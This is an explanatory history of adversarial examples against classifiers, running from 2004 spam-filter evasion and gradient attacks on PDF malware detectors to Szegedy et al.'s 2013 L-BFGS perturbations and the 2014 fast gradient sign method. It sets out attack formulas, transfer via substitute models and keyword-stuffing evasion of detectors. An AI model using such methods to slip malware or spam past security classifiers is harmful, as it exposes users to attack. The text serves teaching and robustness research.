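# Adversarial examples for single images, and how they led to universal perturbations

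## Image classifiers, and attacks on them before deep networks were tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The best-known cases concern image classifiers, models that assign a label such as "ostrich" or "car" to a picture. The change is called a perturbation. A per-image perturbation, r(x), is a small change computed for one image x. A universal perturbation, v, is a single small change that alters the model's label on most images. Researchers first reported per-image perturbations of deep networks in 2013 and universal perturbations in 2016. The 2016 algorithm repeatedly runs a per-image method as its inner step.

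### From pixel values to a label

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A gray-scale picture of 28 by 28 pixels becomes a vector x of 784 pixel values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1; a colour picture has three values per pixel. The model combines these numbers with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, and produces one score per class, z₁ to z_k. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities,

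$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}},$$

which are positive and add up to 1. The class with the largest probability becomes the label. In a linear classifier each score is just a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. A deep network stacks many layers of such sums, with a simple nonlinear function after each.

Training uses a measure of error called the loss, usually the cross-entropy loss −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label y. The loss is 0.01 when this probability is 0.99, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights (the rate at which the loss changes with each weight) and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. It repeats this step many times over many images.

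An attacker uses the same calculus but keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. This input gradient is the direction in pixel space in which the loss rises fastest at the given image, so a short step along it makes the correct label less probable. Backpropagation, the chain-rule procedure that computes the weight gradient, can also compute the input gradient with about the same amount of computation, so anyone who has a network's weights and can train it can also attack it.

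Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on how it is measured. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. If an attacker changes each of 784 pixel values by 0.06, about 15 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.06 and the ℓ2 norm is √(784 × 0.06²) = 0.06 × 28 = 1.68. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the same change to each of them gives the same ℓ∞ norm but an ℓ2 norm of about 23, so an ℓ2 norm is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the image.

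The decision boundary is the surface in pixel space where the model's label changes, and its normal at a point is the direction perpendicular to the surface there. For a linear model with two classes and a single score g(x) = w·x + b, the boundary is the flat surface g(x) = 0. The weight vector w is both the normal to this surface and the gradient of the score, and an image x lies at a distance |g(x)|/‖w‖₂ from the surface. Since w does not depend on x, the shortest way across the boundary has the same direction for every image on a given side, and a long enough step in that direction moves all of them across the boundary. If the boundary is curved, the normal varies from point to point. An attacker can still compute the best direction for each image separately, but whether any single direction works for most images has to be tested experimentally.

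Much of the experimental work uses three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. ImageNet is far larger and contains full-size photographs, and the version commonly used for classification has more than a million of them in 1,000 classes.

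By 2013 deep networks had the best results on image classification, and Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described an expectation that came with this success in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. A change too small to see does not turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another, so a network that does well on test images should give the correct label a high probability everywhere within some small radius of such an image. A bolder argument of the time held that many nonlinear layers let a network generalise to images far from any training image in pixel distance, such as a familiar object from a new viewpoint. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that this argument also took for granted that the network was reliable very close to a training image. The same paper showed that the expectation was wrong, because small changes to single images made deep networks misclassify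 them.

### Evasion of spam filters

People who built classifiers for security work had less reason for confidence, because they faced opponents who wanted the classifiers to fail. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who incurs a penalty for each change to a message. Their filter was naive Bayes, which gives every word a contribution, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail, and blocks a message when the sum exceeds a threshold. The adversary looks for the changes with the smallest total penalty that bring the sum below the threshold. In general this is an NP-hard knapsack problem, but Dalvi and colleagues gave a dynamic-programming method that approximates the answer to any desired accuracy. If the adversary may only add words,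 and each carries the same penalty, the best strategy is to add the most legitimate-looking words first.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the attack on a corpus with 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of them before the attack and all 481 once the adversary could add up to 20 words to each. When the adversary replaced words with synonyms instead, the filter missed 408. They then built a second filter that accounts for the adversary's best strategy, and it missed only 93 of the messages with added words. This result depends on each side knowing the other's costs and parameters, which they admitted is unlikely in practice.

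In *Adversarial Learning*, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could reverse-engineer a linear classifier to get a single message past it with as little change as possible. Their *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* bears more closely on universal perturbations, because it looked for lists of words that would help spam in general. They trained two kinds of filter on messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up one weight per feature and compare the total with a threshold. An attacker with no access to the filter, who compared word frequencies in public spam archives with those in ordinary English text, could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. An attacker who could send test messages to the filter could do the same with 30. Adding random dictionary words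 made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them.

Such a list closely resembles a universal perturbation, in that the attacker finds it once and adds it to many messages. It works because a linear filter applies the same weights to every input, as explained above for flat boundaries.

### The gradient-based attack of 2013

Many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the subject by two of its participants, recounts a 2013 result by Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov on detecting malicious PDF files. The detector was a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the training examples on either side and can curve that boundary using a similarity function called a kernel. Šrndić and Laskov's most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded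 for only 0.025% of the malicious files. They thought the classifier's nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli reply that the strategy suited linear classifiers and was not a fair test of a nonlinear one. An attacker can evade a nonlinear classifier without inverting the transformation by using the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to its input, which gives the direction of steepest change at any point.

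Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, turned this into an algorithm. (The year is that of the copy posted online. The paper itself dates from 2013, and Šrndić and Laskov are among its authors.) Let g(x) be a score that is positive for inputs the classifier takes to be malicious and negative for those it takes to be legitimate. Starting from a malicious sample x⁰, the attacker solves

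$$\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max},$$

where d is a distance suited to the application. The attacker goes for the lowest score within the budget and does not stop at the boundary, because a defender could undo a bare crossing by adjusting the threshold a little. The method is gradient descent. At each step the attacker computes the gradient of g, moves a short way against it, and projects the point back whenever it has left the permitted region.

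Biggio and colleagues anticipated that plain descent can stall where g is flat, or drift into parts of the input space with no training data, where the values of g mean little. They therefore added a second term to the objective, which they called mimicry, that rewards closeness to known legitimate samples and has a weight λ.

In a small MNIST experiment, they trained a linear SVM on 100 images to separate two digits, then altered a "3" until the classifier labeled it a "7". The attack could change gray levels by at most 5,000 in total, summed over all pixels. Spread evenly, that is about 6 levels out of 255 per pixel, but the same total could also turn about 20 pixels from black to white. Without mimicry, the altered image fooled the classifier while looking only faintly like a "7". Adding mimicry made it a visible blend of the two digits. Biggio and Roli later described these digits as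 the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear learning algorithms, but "nonlinear" is an overstatement, since the target in the original paper was an SVM with a linear kernel.

In their more serious experiment, on PDF files, Biggio and colleagues took 500 malicious and 500 harmless files and represented each by how often about 100 keywords occur in it. They let the attacker only add keywords, since removing content tends to break a PDF. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files, and counted the malicious files it missed. Adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear SVM. The attack on the linear SVM mostly raised the count of the same keyword, usually "/Linearized", because the gradient of a linear score is the same at every file. SVMs with a curved boundary took somewhat more added keywords to evade.

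Neural networks with one hidden layer mostly resisted the plain attack, largely because the attack's search failed rather than because the networks were robust. The output of these networks passes through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so every component of the input gradient is multiplied by g(x)(1 − g(x)). At an output of 0.999 this factor is about 0.001. For many malicious files the gradient was so close to zero that the descent made no progress. When Biggio and colleagues added the mimicry term, which supplies a direction of its own, the attacker evaded the networks far more often.

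They also tried an attacker who knows the type of classifier and the features but has neither the trained model nor its training data. This attacker collects 100 samples, labels them by querying the target, trains a substitute on them and attacks the substitute. The resulting files evaded the target almost as often as files computed with full knowledge. This was an early case of transfer, in which an adversarial example made with one model also fools another.

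### Who was first

Biggio and Roli object to dating the field from 2014, when the deep-network finding appeared at a conference. They date it from the spam work of 2004, and point to a 2006 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, a dedicated workshop in 2007 and defences for linear classifiers before 2010. They say deep-learning researchers later rediscovered substitute models and iterative attacks with projected gradients, both of which are in the 2013 evasion paper. The evidence for this is good, and the paper's pseudocode includes the projection step. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) divides the credit similarly. It traces early evasion attacks to work from 1988 and 2004, says Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently discovered the gradient-based method in 2013, and credits Szegedy and colleagues with the term "adversarial examples".

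Being first with the method does not make a group first with the finding, though. Biggio and Roli say that the two groups had different aims. The security researchers wanted to evade a detector, so they asked how far an attacker could lower its score with a limited change to the input. Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what deep networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change that would alter a label. Biggio and Roli think this is a poor test of security, since a real attacker would change the input as much as the limit allowed. That is a fair point about security, but the search for the smallest change showed how small it could be.

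The earlier attacks did not have to be invisible. A spam message with 20 extra words still advertises its product, and a PDF with 10 extra keywords still carries its exploit, whether or not anyone notices the additions. Szegedy and colleagues found changes to pictures that people could hardly see, although they had expected their search to alter the background or the shape of the object. They also attacked large networks trained on photographs, whereas the neural networks attacked earlier had a single hidden layer and took about a hundred keyword counts as input.

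## 2013: a small change to one image makes a deep network misclassify it

Szegedy and colleagues reported two findings, the first about hidden units, which are the individual numbers a network computes in its inner layers. To learn what a unit responds to, researchers would collect the images that gave it the highest values and look for what those images had in common, such as white flowers. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random weighted sums of the units in a layer, and the images seemed to have just as much in common. They concluded that single units are no more meaningful than random combinations of units. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, a set of slides for a statistics reading group, Cosma Shalizi (2014) was unimpressed by both the practice and the criticism of it, because people readily find a theme in any random collection.

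The second finding was that adversarial examples exist, and this is why people still read the paper. In 2024 the machine-learning conference ICLR named the paper runner-up for its first test-of-time award (NYU, *Runner up for test-of-time award at ICLR '24*, 2024).

### Searching for the smallest change

Take an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier f that returns a label, and a wrong label l that the attacker has chosen. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the perturbation r that solves

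$$\min_r \; \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m .$$

The first condition is that the network assigns the chosen label l to x + r, and the second is that x + r is still a valid image. The solution r(x) depends on both x and l.

One difficulty is that f returns only a label, which stays constant as r changes and then jumps at the decision boundary, so f has no useful gradient to follow. The shape of the region where f returns l is another. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, pointed out that even a linear classifier gives a non-convex problem if the attacker will accept any wrong label. The correctly labelled images then form a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), and the attacker needs the nearest point outside it, which could lie beyond any of its faces. Fixing l in advance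 removes this difficulty for a linear classifier, because the region where l has the highest score is convex, but in a deep network that region can have any shape.

Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with a term in the objective:

$$\min_r \; c\,\|r\|_2 + \text{loss}(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m .$$

The loss is computed as if l were the correct label, so it is low when the network gives l a high probability. Unlike the predicted label, the loss changes smoothly with the pixel values, so the attacker can use its input gradient to reduce it. The constant c sets the size of the penalty on distortion.

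A linear model with two classes shows what c does. Suppose the score g(x) = w·x + b is negative at the image, the target label requires a positive score, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−g)). Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the best perturbation points along w. If its length is t, the objective is

$$c\,t + \log\!\left(1 + e^{-(g(x) + \|w\|_2 t)}\right),$$

and setting its derivative with respect to t to zero gives

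$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,g(x) + \|w\|_2 t}} = \frac{c}{\|w\|_2} .$$

On the decision boundary, the new score is 0 and the left-hand side is 1/2. If c is larger than ‖w‖₂/2, the minimiser stops short of the boundary and the attack fails. If c is smaller, the minimiser crosses the boundary and overshoots further as c decreases. As c rises towards ‖w‖₂/2, t falls towards |g(x)|/‖w‖₂, the exact distance from the image to the boundary.

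So the attacker wants the largest c that still produces the label l. The paper specifies the smallest, which must be a slip, since a c close to zero would barely penalize distortion. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) repeat the slip in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) describe raising c until the attack succeeds in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, which is the wrong direction when c multiplies the norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016) avoid the problem in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* by describing a search for whichever c gives the closest adversarial example.

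For each value of c, Szegedy and colleagues minimised the objective with box-constrained L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno). Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. Newton's method also uses the second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes, to choose a better direction and step length. But for a photograph with 150,528 pixel values, the table of second derivatives would have more than 22 billion entries. L-BFGS stores only its last few steps and the change in the gradient over each, and uses these to estimate the effect of the second derivatives. In each iteration, it computes the input gradient, combines it with the stored history to get a direction, and chooses how far to move. The box-constrained version also keeps each pixel value between 0 and 1.

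Tabacof and Valle described the full procedure for their own version, in which the constant multiplies the loss instead of the norm, so the program looks for the smallest constant that succeeds. It starts with a tiny constant and doubles it until L-BFGS finds an image with the target label. It then repeatedly halves the interval between a constant that fails and one that succeeds. Each run of L-BFGS starts from the last perturbation found, stores 15 past steps and stops after at most 150 iterations. The attacker repeats the whole search for every image.

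Szegedy and colleagues noted that penalising the norm in this way would find the smallest perturbation if the loss were convex. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so L-BFGS may settle in a local minimum and miss a smaller perturbation. The distortions they reported may therefore be larger than necessary to cause misclassification.

### Photographs and digits

Szegedy and colleagues tried the attack on networks of very different sizes. One was AlexNet, a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters at every position in the image) that had won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Another was QuocNet, which had about a billion weights and was trained without labels on some ten million images from YouTube. They added a simple classifier on top of QuocNet to separate cars from everything else. The remaining networks were small ones for MNIST digits. The researchers reported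 that, for every network and every image they tried, the search found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye.

The best-known figure in the paper shows photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly, the perturbations magnified ten times, and the perturbed photographs. AlexNet labelled every perturbed photograph, including one of a dog, "ostrich, Struthio camelus". According to the caption, the authors chose the images at random and did not select among them afterwards.

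They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value,

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x'_i - x_i)^2}\,,$$

where x′ is the perturbed image and n the number of pixel values. This equals the ℓ2 norm divided by √n. Over 64 images the average for AlexNet was 0.0065, or about 1.7 grey levels out of 255. Sixty-four is a small sample, and the statement that the search always succeeded is an informal one. Tabacof and Valle later produced 125 adversarial images for OverFeat, another ImageNet network, with target labels drawn at random, and also found them practically indistinguishable from the originals.

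According to Akhtar and colleagues, the result shocked computer-vision researchers because many of them had come to think that the Euclidean distance between two images' features in a deep network approximated how different the images look to a person. The result showed that two images could look the same and still get unrelated labels.

Digits needed larger changes per pixel than photographs did. On MNIST, the average distortion that reduced accuracy to 0% was 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units each, and 0.062 for a linear classifier. That is about 15 grey levels, nine times the distortion for AlexNet, and it is visible on a blank background but leaves the digit readable. In ℓ2 norm, the change was smaller for digits, at roughly 1.7 compared with 2.5 for a photograph of 150,528 values.

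Since the linear classifier was as easy to fool as the deeper network, depth could not be the whole cause. Szegedy and colleagues also trained linear classifiers with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Raising the penalty from 10⁻⁴ to 1 increased the distortion needed to fool the classifier from 0.062 to 0.14, but also raised its error on ordinary test images from 7.4% to 20%. Shalizi wondered what adversarial examples would look like for other classifiers and suggested trying a support vector machine, which Biggio and colleagues had already done.

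For comparison, Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the digits, about 17 times that of the adversarial distortion. The noisy digits were hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. High-dimensional geometry explains part of this. Noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel moves an image by only about σ along any direction fixed in advance, however many pixels there are. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 therefore moves a digit by about 1 in the direction that would fool the classifier, while the adversarial perturbation moves it by about 1.7 in that direction. Noise with the same standard deviation as the adversarial perturbation moves it by only about 0.06.

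### Other models and other training sets

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether a perturbation computed for one network depends on accidents of that network, such as its random starting weights. They fed adversarial examples made for one MNIST model to the others. The table gives error rates for four of their six models, both on these examples and under Gaussian noise. The two linear models differ in their weight decay, and the two sigmoid networks have hidden layers of 100 and 200 units.

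| Examples made for | Distortion | Linear, decay 10⁻⁴ | Linear, decay 10⁻² | Sigmoid, 100 units | Sigmoid, 200 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, decay 10⁻⁴ | 0.062 | 100% | 11.7% | 2% | 3.9% |
| Linear, decay 10⁻² | 0.1 | 87.1% | 100% | 35.9% | 27.3% |
| Sigmoid, 100 units | 0.058 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 100% | 6.6% |
| Sigmoid, 200 units | 0.065 | 38.2% | 14% | 20.3% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 5.0% | 10.1% | 0% | 0% |
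| Gaussian noise | 0.3 | 15.6% | 11.3% | 5% | 4.3% |

Adversarial examples made for one model can also fool other models, but the success rate varies widely. Examples made for the linear model with more weight decay fooled the other linear model 87.1% of the time, while examples made for the smaller sigmoid network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Larger random noise fooled the same network 0% of the time.

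The sizes of the perturbations explain some of the unevenness. The linear model with less weight decay needs an average distortion of 0.062, so a perturbation of 0.1 in roughly the right direction is more than large enough. A perturbation of 0.062 is too small for the model that needs 0.1, and the resulting error of 11.7% is barely above the 10% that this model gets on unaltered training images. More generally, this is a severe test of transfer because the search for the smallest perturbation moves an image only just across its own model's boundary, and another model with a slightly different boundary can easily still classify it correctly.

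All of these models had learned from the same 60,000 digits, so the shared training images might have been responsible. Szegedy and colleagues therefore split the digits into two halves. On the first half they trained two sigmoid networks of different sizes, and on the second half they trained a third with the same layer sizes as the smaller of those two. This time they perturbed test images. Without perturbation, each network misclassified about 2% of them.

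Adversarial examples made for the smaller network trained on the first half fooled the larger network trained on the same half 26.2% of the time, and the network trained on the other half 5.9% of the time. Gaussian noise of a similar size caused errors of 2.2% to 2.6%. Amplifying the perturbations from an average standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.1 raised the error to 98% for the larger network trained on the same half and to 43% for the network trained on the other half. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused errors of no more than 2.8%. (The standard deviations for the perturbations are from the paper's table. The scaling formula and the "40%" increase given in the text don't match them.)

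Amplified examples made for the other two networks fooled networks trained on the opposite half of the images at rates of 22% to 50%. Changing the training images therefore weakened transfer a good deal without removing it. A change of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, so a person would notice the perturbations that produced the high rates. The results also come only from digits and from networks without convolutional layers, and any wrong label counted as a success, even if the attacker had chosen a different one.

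Szegedy and colleagues wrote that these results suggest adversarial examples are "somewhat universal", meaning that an altered image can fool several models. They applied each perturbation only to the image it was computed for. In the 2016 work, "universal" means that one perturbation can fool a model on most images.

### How far a layer can amplify a change

To look for the source of the instability, Szegedy and colleagues measured how much each layer of a network can magnify a small change to its input. Write the network as a chain of layers φ₁ to φ_K. A number L_k is a Lipschitz bound for layer k if, for every input x and every change r,

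$$\|\phi_k(x + r) - \phi_k(x)\|_2 \le L_k\,\|r\|_2 .$$

The whole network then magnifies a change by at most L = L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K. Most layers in AlexNet multiply their input by a matrix of weights W, add constants and replace negative results with zero. The last two operations never increase the distance between two inputs, so the layer's bound is the largest singular value of W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. A convolution is also a matrix multiplication, and Szegedy and colleagues used Fourier transforms to compute its largest singular value. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch, have a bound of 1.

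For AlexNet's five convolutional layers they obtained bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and for its three fully connected layers 3.12, 4 and 4, so a change could start to grow in the first layer. The product of the eight bounds is about 790,000, not counting the network's normalisation layers, which have their own bounds.

The product is only an upper bound. A change to the input would reach it only if, at every layer, the change pointed in exactly the direction that layer stretches most, and such an input may not exist. A large bound therefore does not show that a network has adversarial examples, as "Intriguing properties of neural networks" stresses.

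If the highest class score exceeds the next by a margin M, the vector of scores must move by at least M/√2 before the label can change. A perturbation therefore needs an ℓ2 norm of at least M/(√2 L) to change the label, where L is the bound. A small L would rule out a wide range of perturbations. With L = 790,000 and an illustrative margin of 10, the guarantee covers only perturbations with a norm below about 0.000009. The perturbations found for AlexNet had a norm of about 2.5. The bound does not show whether perturbations between these two sizes can change the label.

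Shalizi found the explanation unpersuasive for a related reason. A Lipschitz constant describes the worst case anywhere in the input space, while adversarial examples occur close to particular images. He thought it more relevant that training rewards correct labels at the training images and doesn't constrain the network's behavior between them, so a network that is erratic at small scales is doing what its designers trained it to do. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that the bounds also don't explain transfer, in which two networks misclassify the same altered image.

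Based on this calculation, one possible remedy was to penalise large bounds during training. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tried a similar approach, penalising each layer's sensitivity to its input. Their networks took larger perturbations to fool than ordinary networks did and lost no significant accuracy, but adversarial examples still existed.

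### Rare but dense

Szegedy and colleagues were puzzled that a network could label nearly all test images correctly and still have an adversarial example close to each of them. They tentatively suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of extremely low probability, so ordinary test images almost never fall into one, but that these pockets are also dense, so one lies close to virtually every test image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers. A real number picked at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

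Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, built a classifier that behaves this way. It separates positive from negative numbers, giving the right answer for every irrational number and the wrong answer for every rational one. It makes no errors on randomly chosen real numbers, although each of them has adversarial examples arbitrarily close by. The idea of adversarial pockets is therefore consistent, but Tanay and Griffin objected that nobody had explained how training a network would create them. A member of Shalizi's reading group observed that being wrong on a dense set of this kind would not affect the average error. Shalizi agreed, but suggested it would be hard to prove that adversarial images of dogs include a countable dense subset.

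If adversarial examples were scattered like the rational numbers, almost any small random change to an adversarial image would restore the correct label. Tabacof and Valle tested this on 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers (a linear one and a convolutional network on MNIST, and OverFeat on ImageNet), adding random noise to each image 100 times at each of several strengths. Many images remained adversarial. Moving all of them out of the adversarial region took considerably stronger noise than the perturbation that had made them adversarial, especially on ImageNet. The correctly labelled originals were even more stable. Stability varied a lot between images, and for OverFeat either nearly all the noisy copies of an image kept their label or nearly all of them lost it.

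Adversarial examples therefore fill regions with some thickness, so the comparison with rational numbers cannot be literally true. The weaker claim, that natural images rarely land in such regions, could still be true. Thick regions also fit the transfer results better, since two networks with slightly different boundaries could share much of a thick region but would be unlikely to share isolated points. A year after the first paper, which Szegedy co-wrote, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy rejected the pocket explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

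### An early trial of adversarial training

The authors also tried training networks on adversarial examples. Computer-vision researchers already trained networks on shifted and distorted copies of their images, but they drew the distortions from the same distribution throughout training. An adversarial example is a distorted copy chosen because the current network misclassifies it.

Szegedy and colleagues trained an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units on ordinary digits mixed with a pool of adversarial examples. They kept replacing a random part of the pool because the old examples became outdated as the weights changed. The error on ordinary test images fell below 1.2%. A network of the same size reached 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so adversarial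 training led to roughly ten fewer errors than dropout, a difference that could easily be chance. It led to about 40 fewer errors than weight decay alone, which is more convincing.

To get this improvement, Szegedy and colleagues had to compute adversarial changes to the output of each layer as well as to the pixels, and train the layers above on the changed outputs. Changes to the higher layers seemed to help most. Goodfellow and colleagues later found that this method does not work best for every kind of network. The 2013 network had sigmoid units, whose outputs cannot exceed 1. Units without an upper limit can make their outputs so large that a small added change no longer matters, and perturbing the input usually worked better for networks with such units.

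The trial measured accuracy on unaltered digits, not resistance to attack. Shalizi remarked that this kind of training might only be moving the adversarial examples around. To find out, researchers would have needed to train many networks and attack each one afresh, with a separate series of L-BFGS runs for every adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues cited the computation these runs required as part of the reason nobody had yet shown that adversarial training could beat dropout on a state-of-the-art benchmark.

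## 2014: the linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples fool deep networks because the networks behave too much like linear models. Researchers had first guessed that the cause was the networks' extreme nonlinearity, perhaps made worse by overfitting, because a sharply bending decision boundary could leave a pocket of wrong labels beside every image. The linear explanation would also account for a 2013 result that was hard to explain by nonlinearity, in which a plain linear classifier of MNIST digits proved as easy to fool as a network with two hidden layers.

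### Many small changes to one weighted sum

The argument starts from the limited precision of digital images. An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as one of 256 levels and discards anything finer. A classifier has no good reason to change its answer because of a perturbation too small for the file to record. But take a linear score w·x + b and add a perturbation r:

$$w\cdot(x+r) + b = (w\cdot x + b) + w\cdot r .$$

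Suppose no pixel value may change by more than ε. The shift w·r is a sum of terms w_i r_i, and each term is largest when r_i has size ε and the same sign as w_i. The best perturbation is therefore r = ε sign(w), and it shifts the score by

$$w\cdot r = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \|w\|_1 = \varepsilon\, m\, n ,$$

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights, m is their average size and n is the number of pixel values. The limit ε stays the same however large the image is, but the shift grows with n.

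With 784 inputs, weights that all have size 0.05, and ε = 0.25, the shift is 784 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 9.8. In a two-class logistic model, that would take the probability of the correct label from 99% to about 0.5%. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each pixel value goes up or down by 0.25. Most of the terms cancel, and the typical shift is 0.25 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.35, which would lower the same probability from 99% to 98.6%. The chosen signs do 28 times as much as the random ones, and 28 is √784. For a photograph with 150,528 values the ratio would be 388. (Weights of unequal size give a smaller ratio, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂.)

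Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in plain sight. A linear model responds only to the part of its input that lines up with its weights, even if that part is too faint for a person to notice.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" extended the argument to deep networks by pointing to how people build them. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes on its weighted sum if the sum is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Designers make both from straight pieces because gradients pass through these easily, which makes the network easier to train. Sigmoid units are curved, but designers tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly in the nearly straight middle of the curve for the same reason. On this view, deep networks are easy to fool with small perturbations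 because they were designed to be easy to train.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

If a network is roughly linear near an image, an attacker can treat its loss as linear there. Write J(x) for the loss at image x with its correct label, and g for the input gradient. For a small perturbation,

$$J(x + r) \approx J(x) + g\cdot r .$$

This is the same problem as before with g in place of w, and it has the same solution:

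$$r(x) = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g) .$$

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). By the linear estimate it raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁.

The sign appears because an ℓ∞ limit restricts the change to each pixel value separately, so the attacker changes every pixel by the maximum amount, even where the gradient is tiny. An ℓ2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, so a larger change to one pixel leaves less room for the others. The attacker then does best to change each pixel in proportion to its gradient, with r = εg/‖g‖₂.

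FGSM needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The L-BFGS attack of 2013 needed many of each for every image. An FGSM attacker fixes the size of the perturbation in advance instead of searching for the smallest one, takes one step to increase the loss for the correct label, and checks whether the prediction changes.

For logistic regression with two classes the method is exact. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let the model give label 1 the probability σ(w·x + b), where σ is the sigmoid function. The loss is ζ(−y(w·x + b)), with ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ). Since ζ always increases with z, the most damaging perturbation is the one that lowers y(w·x + b) the most. That is r = −εy sign(w), which lowers it by ε‖w‖₁. The worst loss an attacker can cause is therefore

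$$\zeta\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x + b)\big) .$$

The paper gives the adversarial loss as ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), which is correct only for y = 1. For y = −1, this expression is lower than the loss on the unaltered image, although an attack should raise the loss.

For logistic regression trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In this model, the sign of the gradient depends only on the weights and the label, so every 3 received the same perturbation and every 7 received its negative.

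### Error rates, and the panda

Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM against several kinds of model. In the table, confidence is the average probability a model gave to its wrong labels.

| Model | Images | ε | Error | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
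| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | – |
| Radial-basis-function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

On MNIST, a perturbation of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels. FGSM changes practically every pixel by that much, so the ℓ2 norm is about 7, compared with about 1.7 for the L-BFGS perturbations of digits. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the size, arguing that an MNIST pixel means either "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier ought to cope with shifts of 0.25 in either direction, and people read the altered digits easily. The CIFAR-10 figure is on a different scale because they had preprocessed the photographs to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

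The method became famous through a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, labelled the photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, but after an FGSM step with ε = 0.007 it labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The figure also shows the sign pattern as an image, which GoogLeNet labelled "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. According to the caption, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. In a later article for a general audience, Goodfellow (*Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*) added that the change did not alter the 8-bit version of the picture used for publication. Saving the altered panda in that form would therefore have saved the original, so the attack as demonstrated requires feeding numbers directly into the network. The panda is also a single example, and the original paper reports no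 error rate for ImageNet.

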